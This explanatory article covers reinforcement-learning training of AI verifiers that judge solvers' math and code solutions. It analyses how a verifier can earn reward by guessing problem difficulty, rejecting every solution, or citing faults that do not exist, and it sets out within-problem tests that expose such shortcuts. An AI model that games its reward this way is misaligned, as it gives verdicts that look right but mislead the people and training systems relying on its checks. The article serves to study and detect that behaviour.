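# Filtering training problems so that an AI verifier learns to find errors instead of guessing difficulty

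## How a verifier is trained by reinforcement learning

A verifier is a language model that judges whether a solution to a problem is correct. The solution usually comes from another language model, the solver, and the problem is usually mathematical because mathematical answers are easy to compare with known ones. Developers often train verifiers by reinforcement learning, in which the verifier writes out some reasoning, ends with a verdict, and earns a reward if the verdict is right. But the verifier can reach the right verdict without checking the solution. If the solver succeeds on every easy problem and fails on every hard one, the verifier only has to recognise which problems are hard. A common remedy is to drop problems on which the solver's attempts all succeed or all fail. *Heimdall* (Shi and Jin, 2025), a paper from ByteDance, describes this step as critical to training its verifier.

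### What verifiers are for

The oldest use of a verifier is to choose among several attempts at a problem. A solver that fails on its first try may succeed on its tenth, and the verifier has to pick out the correct one. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) describes an early system that sampled 100 solutions to each test problem, ranked them with a verifier and returned the one with the highest score, a method called Best-of-N. In a variant described in *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026), the candidate answers go to a vote weighted by the verifier's scores. The gains can be large. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) used a much smaller model to select among solutions from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, which raised the share of grade-school word problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. All the candidates answer the same problem, so a verifier helps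 only to the extent that its scores differ between them.

A verifier can also supply the reward for training another model. Reinforcement learning for mathematics usually rewards the solver for reaching the reference answer, but a proof may have no final answer to compare. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, therefore trained a verifier to grade proofs 0, 0.5 or 1 and used the grade as the reward for a model that writes proofs. That model solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, using a long search in which it refined its own proofs and checked them repeatedly. The verifier's mistakes matter more in this role than in selection, because the model in training can learn to produce whatever the verifier wrongly accepts.

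People cannot check some work piece by piece. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) defines scalable oversight as the problem of giving accurate training supervision to increasingly powerful models, whose outputs people may no longer be able to verify efficiently. Code is a common example. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company's automated reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company by October 2025. Programmers inside the company changed the code in response to 52.7% of its comments. The team keeps this reviewer separate from the checks it uses as rewards in training. A training check can raise false alarms as long as it catches most errors, but if a reviewer raises many, people soon stop reading its comments. They also need to know where the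 bug is, not just that the code is incorrect.

### Scores and written verdicts

The simpler kind of verifier is a classifier. It takes a problem and a solution and outputs an estimate of the probability that the solution is correct. Developers train it on solutions already labeled correct or wrong, adjusting the model until its estimates fit the labels. It doesn't produce any written reasoning that a person could inspect.

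A generative verifier writes text before it decides. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a man who cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to three streaming services. One costs $10, and the other two cost $10 each, less 20% for buying them together. The solution misses the word "each", prices the pair at $8 instead of $16, and concludes that he saves $42 instead of $34. A classifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. The generative verifier checked it line by line, recomputed the price of the pair and rejected the solution, with an average score of 0.0015 over repeated checks. The gap was smaller on a wrong solution to a harder algebra problem, which the classifier scored 0.827 and the generative verifier 0.438, only slightly below one half. Across the paper's benchmarks, though, the verifiers that reasoned first selected better solutions than the classifiers did.

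Zhang and colleagues trained their verifier to imitate written checks that another model had produced. They found that when they generated many checks and kept those with the right verdict, the ones they kept were still often poor, because a guess between "yes" and "no" is right half the time. Showing the other model a correct solution for comparison improved the checks. Reinforcement learning needs no example checks, because the verifier writes its own and the reward strengthens whatever led to right verdicts. But it has the same weakness as selecting checks by their verdicts, since a lucky guess still counts as a success.

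*Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) also distinguishes outcome verification, which checks only whether the final result is correct, from process verification, which assesses each step. The two are easy to confuse in a generative verifier, because its text may go through the solution step by step even though its training scores only the judgement on the outcome.

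### From problems to labelled solutions

Training starts with a collection of problems that have reference answers. The solver attempts each problem several times (16 in Shi and Jin's case), sampling randomly so that the attempts differ. A simple program then extracts the final answer from each attempt and labels the attempt 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Each training example is a triple (*x*, *s*, *y*), where *x* is the problem, *s* is one solution and *y* is its label. Sixteen attempts at a problem yield sixteen triples with the same *x*.

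The share of correct attempts is the problem's pass rate. For *n* attempts with labels *y*₁ to *yₙ*,

pass rate of *x* = (*y*₁ + *y*₂ + … + *yₙ*) / *n*.

If 12 of 16 attempts are correct, the pass rate is 0.75. The pass rate depends on both the problem and the solver, so a stronger solver would raise it. It is also an estimate from a small sample. A solver that gets a problem right 95% of the time will get all 16 attempts right in about 44% of samples, and the solver will then appear never to fail on that problem.

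Some of the labels are wrong. A rule that compares answers may not recognise a correct one in an unexpected format, such as a fraction where the reference has a decimal. In *HSRM* (2026), a language model rechecked the labels on about 255,000 sampled solutions and changed 7,788 of them (3.1%), mostly because the rule had marked correct answers wrong. The rule also labels some solutions correct that reach the right answer by flawed reasoning, because *y* records only whether the final answer matches and nothing about the steps. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* already acknowledged this problem, which rechecking final answers cannot catch.

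Next, the verifier is given each problem and solution without the label *y*. It is prompted to write its reasoning *z* about the solution and then a verdict *v*, again 1 or 0. A program compares *v* with *y*. Shi and Jin set the reward at +1 if the two agree and −1 if they do not; *ReSI-Math* (2026), which trains a judge in the same way, uses 1 and 0.

The solver and the verifier can be the same model, as in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026). At every training step, the model answered a batch of problems, the rule labelled the answers, and the model then judged a selection of them. The solutions therefore reflect the model's current mistakes, whereas a fixed solver supplies one set of solutions for the whole of training.

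### From a verdict to an update

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and it assigns a probability to every token it might write next. Policy-gradient learning, the family of methods in use here, works directly on those probabilities. ("Policy" is the field's word for the model in training.) The verifier responds to a prompt *q* with some text *o*, consisting of its reasoning and verdict, and the text earns a reward *r*. The training algorithm then shifts the model's parameters *θ* so as to make that text more or less probable in future:

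change in *θ* ∝ *A* × ∇ log π(*o* | *q*).

Here π(*o* | *q*) is the probability of the text given the prompt, and the gradient ∇ log π is the direction to move the parameters to raise that probability. The advantage *A* sets the sign and size of the move, so the text becomes more probable when *A* is positive and less probable when it is negative.

The reward itself could serve as *A*, but learning would be noisy. It works better to ask whether the verifier did better or worse than expected, and so the algorithm subtracts a baseline *b*, an estimate of the reward the verifier usually gets on that prompt:

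*A* = *r* − *b*.

Suppose the verifier judges a certain solution correctly nine times in ten. With rewards of +1 and −1, its average reward is 0.8. Another right verdict has an advantage of 0.2 and changes the verifier little, while a wrong one has an advantage of −1.8 and changes it much more. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that subtracting a baseline that depends only on the prompt leaves the average direction of the updates unchanged. The subtraction reduces how much individual updates vary around that average.

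The two algorithms that recur in work on verifiers differ mainly in where they get the baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017), learns it by training a second network, the value network, alongside the verifier. At each token, the value network predicts how much reward is still to come, so the advantage can vary from token to token. If the predicted reward jumps after a certain sentence, the tokens of that sentence get the credit. PPO also clips each update so that no single batch can move the probabilities very far. The drawback is the value network, which is typically about as large as the model being trained and which *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) describes as notoriously unstable to train.

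Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, keeps the clipping and does away with the value network. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the method, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and takes their mean reward as the baseline. It then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group:

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

If six of eight responses to a verification prompt give the right verdict, each of the six gets an advantage of about 0.58 and each of the other two gets about −1.73. The advantages are the same whether the rewards are +1 and −1 or 1 and 0, because subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation removes the difference in offset and scale. If all eight responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. With a reward only at the end, every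 token of a response receives the same advantage, so training makes a shrewd observation and an irrelevant remark in the same response both more likely or both less likely. Using the group's mean as the baseline takes little compute, but a mean of eight rewards is only a rough estimate of the expected reward for the prompt.

The solver's sixteen attempts at a problem determine the pass rate. The group in GRPO consists instead of the verifier's responses to one of those attempts, and its mean reward measures how reliably the verifier judges that attempt. If the solver succeeds on half of its attempts at a problem, the verifier may still judge some of them correctly every time.

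Shi and Jin used PPO, while Chen and colleagues and Shao and colleagues used GRPO. The training produces better judges, at least by the measure it optimises. Chen and colleagues tested three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 on solutions written by a different model. Training the 1.5-billion-parameter model on verdicts raised its judging accuracy from 45.6% to 62.3%, while training it to solve problems instead left the figure at 45.9%. The 3-billion-parameter model rose from 59.8% to 65.7% with training on verdicts and fell to 55.2% with training on solving. The two kinds of training helped the 7-billion-parameter model almost equally, raising its accuracy from 64.5% to 69.5% with verdicts and to 68.8% with solving. Learning to solve problems may therefore improve judging in some models, but it is not a dependable substitute for training on verdicts.

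### What the reward leaves out

The reward is computed only from the verdict *v* and the label *y*, each a single bit. It does not take into account the reasoning *z* or the location of any error in *s*. PPO divides credit more finely, but its value network learns from the same final reward, so PPO can credit a sentence for making a correct verdict more likely, but not for being true.

Shao and colleagues saw that their proof verifier could earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right grade while objecting to faults that did not exist. This was possible even though the labels came from human experts and had three grades instead of two. The basic reward depended on how close the verifier's grade came to the expert's, and it gave "no direct supervision on the identified issues themselves".

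In the streaming example, the solution is labeled 0 because $42 is the wrong answer. The verifier rejects it in three different responses. The first correctly points out that the solution ignores the word "each". The second objects to subtracting $18 from $60, although that step is correct. In the third, the verifier rejects the solution without reading it, on the grounds that solvers tend to fail on word problems with discounts. All three responses receive the same reward.

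## How a judge can earn reward by guessing difficulty

Shi and Jin warn that training on uniform problems, whose sampled solutions are all correct or all wrong, can bias a verifier toward accepting solutions to easy problems and rejecting solutions to hard ones. How much reward the verifier can earn this way depends only on the problems' pass rates.

### What a judge can score without the solution

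Suppose a judge sees a problem but not the solution. If the problem's pass rate is *p*, the verdict "correct" is right with probability *p* and the verdict "wrong" with probability 1 − *p*. A judge that says "correct" a fraction *q* of the time is right with probability *qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*). That always lies between the other two values, so the judge does best by always giving the likelier verdict, and its accuracy on the problem is then the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. Averaging over *N* problems with equally many solutions each gives the problem-only accuracy, the best score possible without looking at any solution:

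problem-only accuracy = (1/*N*) × Σ max(*pₓ*, 1 − *pₓ*).

The judge only needs an estimate of *p* accurate enough to show whether the solver fails on the problem more often than it succeeds.

An example training set has 100 problems with 16 solutions each. The solver always succeeds on 30 of the problems and always fails on 20. It gets 12 of 16 solutions right on another 25 problems and 4 of 16 on the last 25. The table shows how many verdicts are right for a judge that calls every solution correct and for one that gives the more likely verdict for each problem.

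| Problems | Correct solutions to each | Right verdicts, always "correct" | Right verdicts, guessing difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 16 of 16 | 480 of 480 | 480 of 480 |
| 20 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 320 | 320 of 320 |
| 25 | 12 of 16 | 300 of 400 | 300 of 400 |
| 25 | 4 of 16 | 100 of 400 | 300 of 400 |
| All 100 | 880 of 1,600 in total | 880 of 1,600 (55%) | 1,400 of 1,600 (87.5%) |

With rewards of +1 and −1, always answering "correct" earns 0.10 per verdict on average, and guessing difficulty earns 0.75. Even a guesser that picks the likelier verdict for only 80% of the problems in each row gets 72.5% of verdicts right. But a guesser is useless for choosing among the sixteen attempts at a problem, because it gives them all the same verdict.

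The labels in this example are nearly balanced, at 55% correct and 45% wrong, but that does not stop the guesser. The same problem arose in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about images. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found that for questions beginning "Do you see a", answering "yes" without looking at the image scored 87% on a popular dataset. A model they trained on the questions alone scored 48.2% on the whole dataset, against 60.4% for the best model that also saw the images. They pointed out that balancing the answers across the dataset would not be enough, because a model could still guess the answer from a question's wording unless the same question had different answers for different images.

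### Whether difficulty shows in the problem

A verifier can guess difficulty only if the problem contains some clue to how the solver will do. For factual questions, the wording alone is often enough. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) tried to predict whether the language model Llama-3-8B would answer a question correctly. Their predictor had no access to Llama and used a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, which they assumed was too small to hold much factual knowledge. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the predictor was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 54.3% for always guessing the more common outcome.

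Much of the predictor's accuracy came from the subject matter, since Llama was mostly right in some domains and mostly wrong in others. When Seo and colleagues trained and tested the predictor on different domains, its accuracy fell to 55.1%, below the 60.5% it would have scored by always predicting the more common outcome. Question type can also help predict the outcome, because a model that guesses between two options is right half the time.

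In mathematics, the evidence comes mainly from linear probes. A probe is a simple model, here a weighted sum, trained to predict a quantity from a language model's internal activations. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activations after it had read a problem but before it wrote anything, and trained probes to predict whether it would succeed. They measured the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5. For single answers by Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small math model, the probes averaged 0.84 over three benchmarks. A baseline that used only the words of the problem reached 0.64. The words were more informative on programming problems, where the baseline scored 0.86 and the probe 0.91 for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B.

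Stronger solvers were harder to predict. When Lugoloobi and colleagues let the model GPT-OSS-20B reason for longer, its success rate on the mathematics benchmarks rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. Guessing difficulty may therefore earn a judge less reward when the solutions come from a strong reasoning model, at least on problems that the solver sometimes fails. On problems that the solver never fails, a judge can still earn full reward by always answering "correct".

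How hard people find a problem is easier to predict from a model's activations than how hard language models find it. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes on 60 models, using 500 problems from each dataset and testing on held-out problems. For the AMC, a series of American school mathematics competitions, the probes predicted difficulty ratings calculated from students' results. The best probe's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.88 with these ratings, where 1 would mean an identical order. The best result was 0.81 for programming-contest problems, which also had human ratings, but only 0.58 for grade-school word problems rated by language models' results.

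To guess difficulty, though, a verifier has to predict the solver's pass rate, not the human rating. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared the two on the same AMC problems. Their linear probes achieved correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 with human difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's own success rate. Predictions from the problem's words alone had correlations of 0.72 to 0.74 with human difficulty and 0.25 to 0.47 with success rate. The correlations with human difficulty therefore overstate how well a verifier could guess, although it only has to predict whether each pass rate is above or below one half.

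These clues may not carry over to new kinds of problem. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on trivia questions for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes predicted success on other trivia questions with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.83, but on grade-school mathematics the AUROC was only 0.50 to 0.60. A verifier can still earn reward in training from clues that don't transfer, because it sees each problem again with every one of its solutions. It could even memorise the usual verdict for each problem, which would raise its reward in training but fail on new problems.

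Seeing part of a response doesn't guarantee that a judge uses it. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that read a model's hidden states partway through a response and predicted whether the answer would be correct. The probe had an AUROC of 0.683, while a predictor that used features of the question and the model's token probabilities instead scored 0.681. When the probe compared a correct and an incorrect response to the same question, where difficulty cannot help, it scored the correct one higher in 74% of pairs. Some of this success came from when the model stated its answer. In one set, the probe scored the correct response higher in 76% of pairs where the incorrect response stated its answer earlier, but in only 52% of the rest.

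### Why training can stall

In the 100-problem example, a verifier that guesses difficulty could still gain up to 12.5 percentage points by reading the solutions. But a verifier that is just learning to check them will make many mistakes, and the reward does little to reinforce checking.

Suppose its checks come out right with probability *a*, whether the solution is correct or wrong. If it followed every check, its accuracy would be *a*, so checks that are right 70% of the time would earn less than guessing difficulty. It could instead combine the two, overruling its guess only when a check disagrees. Take a problem with a pass rate *p* above one half, where the guess is "correct" and the check finds an error. Out of all solutions to the problem, a share (1 − *p*)*a* are wrong solutions that the check catches, and a share *p*(1 − *a*) are correct solutions that it faults by mistake. Overruling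 the guess pays only if

(1 − *p*)*a* > *p*(1 − *a*), which simplifies to *a* > *p*.

For problems with a pass rate below one half, the same calculation gives *a* > 1 − *p*, so the checks have to be more accurate than the guess they replace. On the mixed problems in the example, they must be right more than 75% of the time. On the uniform problems, the guess is never wrong, so checking cannot help. A verifier that already recognises difficulty gains nothing by improving its checks from 50% to 75% accuracy, and going on to 80% raises its overall accuracy only from 87.5% to 90%.

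The reward ignores the judge's reasoning. When the solver always gets a problem right, a judge that accepts every solution because the problem looks easy is never penalised, but a judge that checks carefully is penalised if it raises a false alarm. A judge that guesses difficulty correctly and gives every solution to a problem the same verdict is penalised only on mixed problems, where some solutions are right and others wrong. In the example, this happens on 200 of the 1,600 solutions. This explanation follows from the reward rule, and nobody seems to have tested it directly on a verifier.

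Work on other neural networks makes it plausible that a judge would learn to guess difficulty. In *gradient starvation*, a feature that a network learns quickly uses up the training signal that would have taught it other features. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which coined the term, analyses a network whose inputs always contain one feature and only sometimes contain a second. The network learns the rarer feature more slowly. In verifier training, difficulty resembles the common feature because every example has it, while reading the solution can improve on a good guess only for mixed problems, which have both correct and incorrect solutions.

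*Gradient Starvation* (2020) explains the effect for cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. Once a network classifies an example confidently by one feature, that example contributes little further gradient, so the network learns little more from it. In a small demonstration, a network had to separate two classes of points in a plane. When horizontal position was just enough to separate them, the network used only that, even with longer training or any of several standard forms of regularisation. The paper also proves, for a linearised network with two coupled features, that strengthening the stronger feature reduces the network's response to the weaker one.

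The guesser in the example still misjudges 200 solutions, because difficulty does not fully separate correct solutions from incorrect ones. Under cross-entropy, confident mistakes produce large gradients that would help correct the guesser, but policy-gradient learning does not produce large gradients for them.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derived the size of the correction for models trained by a form of GRPO to give one of two verdicts. One of their tasks was to say whether a program was correct or buggy. The verdict "correct" earned its reward without any check, while "buggy" earned one only if the model also supplied an input on which the program failed. If *h* is the probability that the model says "buggy" about a given program, then a group of *n* responses pushes it towards that verdict by an expected

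(*n* − 1) × *h*(1 − *h*) × (expected reward for "buggy" − expected reward for "correct").

The middle factor, *h*(1 − *h*), is 0.25 when the verdicts are evenly split and about 0.01 when the model gives one of them 99% of the time. A wrong solution that the verifier accepts 99% of the time therefore produces about a twenty-fifth of the correction that it would at even odds. GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which Bottman and Oblomkov left out, would reduce this decline but not remove it. PPO has the same weakness, because *h*(1 − *h*) comes from the policy gradient and not from the choice of baseline. A verifier that has become confident in its guesses rarely samples the other verdict, so it seldom receives the reward that verdict would have earned.

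The same analysis gives a reason to think a stall could be temporary. Updates on one program change the model's verdicts on others, and training on correct programs made the models more likely to call buggy ones correct too. This effect faded once the models called nearly all the correct programs correct, since those programs then produced almost no updates. In runs where the reward for "buggy" was only just large enough, the models first got worse at detecting buggy programs, with detection falling almost to zero in the programming task, and then recovered. In the one run where Bottman and Oblomkov trained on buggy programs alone, detection rose from the start.

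Uniform problems could have a similar effect on mixed ones. Problems the solver always gets right would push the verifier towards "correct" on other easy-looking problems, and problems the solver always gets wrong would push it towards "wrong" on other hard-looking ones. The verifier's recovery would depend on whether it still gave both verdicts on mixed problems when this push faded. The parallel with *Honesty Is a Race* is loose because the models in that paper faced unequal rewards for their two verdicts, and its experiments did not vary difficulty as a clue.

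### How verifiers behave in practice

Verifiers trained by reinforcement learning sometimes stop using the solution. *Critique to Verify* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that when wrong solutions outnumbered correct ones in the training data, the verifier tended to call every solution false. The same thing happened in a run described in *CoVerRL* (2026) with the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, where the verifier ended up recognising almost no correct answers and rejecting nearly 100% of wrong ones. The labels in that run came from a majority vote among the model's own answers instead of from reference answers.

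These failures are cruder than difficulty guessing, because a verifier that rejects everything ignores both the problem and the solution. They show that rewarding correct verdicts isn't enough to make a verifier check solutions, but they don't show that either verifier had learned to recognise hard problems.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, studied how a problem's difficulty affects judging. They prompted 15 language models, without training them for the task, to verify solutions to 2,347 mathematics problems and about 2,100 problems in general knowledge and verbal reasoning. The same models wrote the solutions. Each model attempted every problem 64 times, and the researchers measured a problem's difficulty by its average pass rate across all the models. For each problem, the verifiers judged eight solutions from each model, four correct and four wrong where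 its attempts included enough of both.

The verifiers accepted correct solutions less often as problems got harder, but their rate of rejecting wrong solutions showed no clear trend. Guessing difficulty would explain only the first result. A judge that ignores the solution treats correct and wrong solutions to a problem alike, so if it accepts only 40% of the correct solutions to hard problems, it should reject about 60% of the wrong ones. Its rate of rejecting wrong solutions would therefore rise with difficulty.

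Zhou and colleagues offer a different explanation. The verifiers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On hard problems they often got the answer wrong, and then rejected correct solutions that disagreed with it. The team used another language model to look for such mistakes in the verifiers' reasoning, and found them in 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems. This also suggests why the verifiers could still detect wrong solutions to hard problems. Two mistaken attempts at a hard problem will often reach different answers, so a verifier that has solved the problem incorrectly may still reject a wrong solution merely because the answers differ. The explanation is incomplete, since most of the false rejections contained no such mistake, and a mistake in the reasoning need not have caused the verdict.

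The verdicts also depended on which solver wrote the solution, which would make no difference to a verifier that only guessed the problem's difficulty. On mathematics problems where every solver had produced at least one wrong solution, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weaker solvers made more obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, while stronger ones reasoned consistently from a false step. These verifiers were therefore basing their verdicts at least partly on the solutions. But none of them had been trained with reinforcement learning on problems with uniform labels, where guessing difficulty would be rewarded.

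## How to tell difficulty guessing from checking

A verifier that guesses difficulty can do well on the usual tests. In the 100-problem example, the guesser judged 87.5% of solutions correctly. Splitting that figure by label does not reveal the guessing, because the guesser accepted 780 of the 880 correct solutions (89%) and rejected 620 of the 720 wrong ones (86%). To detect the guessing, a tester has to compare the verifier's verdicts on different solutions to the same problem, or change the verifier's input and check whether the verdict changes.

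### Why pooled scores hide the shortcut

Researchers usually rate a verifier's scores by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct solution scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. In a pooled AUROC, the two solutions can come from different problems.

A small example in Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, shows how misleading a pooled AUROC can be. A model answers two questions ten times each, getting nine responses right on the first question and one on the second. Every response to the first question gets a score of 1 and every response to the second a score of 0. Of the 100 ways to pair a correct response with a wrong one, 81 pair a correct response to the first question with a wrong response to the second, so the correct one scores higher. In 18 pairs, both responses are to the same question and tie. In the last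 pair, the wrong response scores higher. Counting each tie as half, the pooled AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.9, but within each question it is 0.5, which is chance.

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give a real case with the same numbers. A coding agent solved one programming task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. Scoring every attempt by its task's failure rate gave a pooled AUROC of 0.9 for predicting failures, without any information about the attempts themselves. They also split the pooled figure into two parts:

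pooled AUROC = *w* × (AUROC within problems) + (1 − *w*) × (AUROC across problems),

where *w* is the share of correct–wrong pairs in which both solutions answer the same problem. This share is usually tiny, because each solution can pair with only a few others on its own problem but with solutions to every other problem in the test set. In the 100-problem example, there are 880 × 720 = 633,600 pairs, and only 2,400 of them (0.4%) are within a problem. A judge that scores each solution by its problem's pass rate has a pooled AUROC of 0.94. If it then learned to rank every same-problem pair perfectly, with all other comparisons unchanged, its pooled AUROC would rise by only 0.002.

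In the agent data, an even larger share of pairs came from different tasks or different models, at least 99.93% in the corpora for which Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues report it. On about 80,000 attempts at coding tasks, a score based only on how often the same model failed the same task had a pooled AUROC of 0.945.

Comparing solutions within each problem can overturn a result from pooled data. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) reconstructed a published type of probe that uses a model's hidden states after only four tokens of a solution to predict whether the solution will be correct. The probe's pooled AUROC was 0.849, but its average AUROC within problems was 0.496, about chance, on 22 problems with enough correct and wrong solutions to compare. Its predictions evidently reflected which problem the model was solving and contained no detectable information about whether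 a particular attempt would succeed.

Pooling solutions from several solvers gives a judge another way to score well without checking. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) predicted which agents would succeed at which tasks by subtracting a task's estimated difficulty from an agent's estimated ability. With difficulties fitted to the observed results, the AUROC was 0.937. When they gave every task the same difficulty, it was still 0.715, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised the AUROC to 0.806, although this method cannot distinguish tasks within a benchmark.

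A verifier could also score better by recognising a strong solver's style. Comparing solutions to the same problem does not prevent this if different solvers wrote them. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues therefore hold both the task and the model fixed. A test of a verifier can do the same by comparing one solver's attempts at one problem.

### Comparing solutions to the same problem

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, needed a within-problem measure for a voting method. A model answers a question up to 30 times, attaches a confidence to each response, and the responses vote on the answer with weights based on their confidence. For each question *q*, let *R*⁺ be the set of correct responses, *R*⁻ the set of wrong ones, and *c* the confidence score. Within-question discrimination is

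WQD(*c*) = (1/*N*) × Σ over *q* of Σ over *r* in *R*⁺ and *r′* in *R*⁻ of [*c*(*r*) > *c*(*r′*)],

where the square bracket is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise, and *N* is the total number of such pairs. The result is the share of same-question pairs in which the correct response has the higher confidence.

Researchers more often judge confidence scores by their calibration, meaning that answers with a confidence of 0.95 should be right 95% of the time. Taubenfeld and colleagues point out that a model can be perfectly calibrated by guessing difficulty. If it gets 95% of easy questions and 5% of hard ones right, it can give a score of 0.95 to every answer to an easy question and 0.05 to every answer to a hard one. These scores are useless for weighting a vote because all answers to the same question get the same score. The table gives their results for four ways of scoring confidence,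 averaged over nine models and four datasets. The last column shows how many fewer samples the weighted vote needed than an ordinary majority vote of equal accuracy.

| Source of the confidence score | Calibration error | Within-question discrimination | Samples saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model rates its response 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| The model rates its response from 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
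| Probability of the response's own text | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| Probability of the rating 1, when asked for 0 or 1 | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The best-calibrated method saved the fewest samples, while within-question discrimination put all four methods in the right order, though four methods are not many.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues use a close relative of this measure. For each question, they draw a correct and a wrong response at random, with scores *S*⁺ and *S*⁻, and compute

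within-question AUROC = P(*S*⁺ > *S*⁻) + ½ P(*S*⁺ = *S*⁻).

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues then average over the questions that have both correct and wrong responses, giving each question equal weight. Their measure gives half credit for ties, while the WQD formula gives none, so a judge that gives every solution to a problem the same score gets 0.5 on their measure and 0 on WQD as written. WQD also weights every correct-wrong pair equally, so some problems count more than others. With 16 attempts, a problem with eight correct solutions has 64 pairs and a problem with fifteen has only 15, so the first gets over four times the weight. A verifier that often misses the one bad solution among fifteen good ones will therefore score higher on WQD than on their measure.

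The AUROC also works for accept-or-reject verdicts. If a verifier accepts a share *a* of the correct solutions to a problem and a share *b* of the wrong ones, its AUROC on that problem is (1 + *a* − *b*) / 2. A difficulty guesser has *a* = *b* and scores 0.5, however well it predicts the pass rate. In *Variation in Verification*, *a* fell as problems got harder, even when computed problem by problem, while *b* showed no clear trend. By this formula, the verifiers were worse at telling correct solutions from wrong ones on hard problems.

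Zhou, Zhu and colleagues applied their measure to token certainty, which is how strongly a model favours its preferred next token as it writes. Five models from the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS families answered questions from three benchmarks: the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The researchers calculated certainty in four ways: the log probability of the most likely token, the negative entropy of the top 20 tokens, the average negative log probability of those 20, and the gap in log probability between the first and the twentieth. They averaged each of these over all the tokens in a response to get the response's score.

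All four measures were better at telling easier questions from harder ones than at telling correct from incorrect responses to the same question. The gap measure had a within-question AUROC of 0.615. When two questions were compared, it was higher for the one the model answered more accurately 74.0% of the time. For the log probability of the most likely token, the figures were 0.528 and 65.9%. The cross-question figure was higher in all 60 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, though the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in only 34.

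Part of this advantage came from questions that a model always or never got right. When Zhou, Zhu and colleagues excluded those questions, the gap measure's cross-question figure fell from 74.0% to 66.6%, and its lead over the within-question figure was no longer clearly different from zero. The study measured how certain a model was while writing an answer, not the verdicts of a trained verifier, so it cannot show how much verifiers guess.

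*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) comes closer to verification. Two models each wrote up to ten programs per problem and then judged each program with a single "Yes" or "No". When Qwen3-Coder-30B judged programs in Python, C++ and Java, its probability of "Yes" had a pooled AUROC of about 0.76 but only 0.63 within problems. Campos and colleagues also trained predictors on the models' hidden states. On a programming language not used in training, these predictors had a within-problem AUROC of at most 0.64, while their pooled AUROC reached 0.81. On the language used in training, the predictors for the other model, gpt-oss-20b, reached 0.69 to 0.78 within problems. Campos and colleagues did not train either model to judge, so the gap shows only that a judge's scores can track difficulty even when its training did not reward guessing.

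Within-problem measures need more data than pooled ones. A test set with only one solution per problem contains no same-problem pairs. In that case, Bulut's alternative is to predict correctness from the problem alone and see whether adding information about the attempt improves the prediction. Even with several solutions per problem, the estimate can be imprecise. For one corpus with ten attempts at each of 500 tasks, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues calculated that they could reliably detect a within-task AUROC only if it was above about 0.55.

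A score well above 0.5 rules out pure difficulty guessing, but the verifier may still be using something other than the reasoning. Bulut found three problems where a probe fitted to the individual problem could pick out failed solutions from their first four tokens, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92. On two of them, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, because the model had answered without reasoning. To show that a verifier finds the error itself, you need a different kind of test, such as a benchmark in which the first wrong step is marked.

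### Hiding or swapping part of the input

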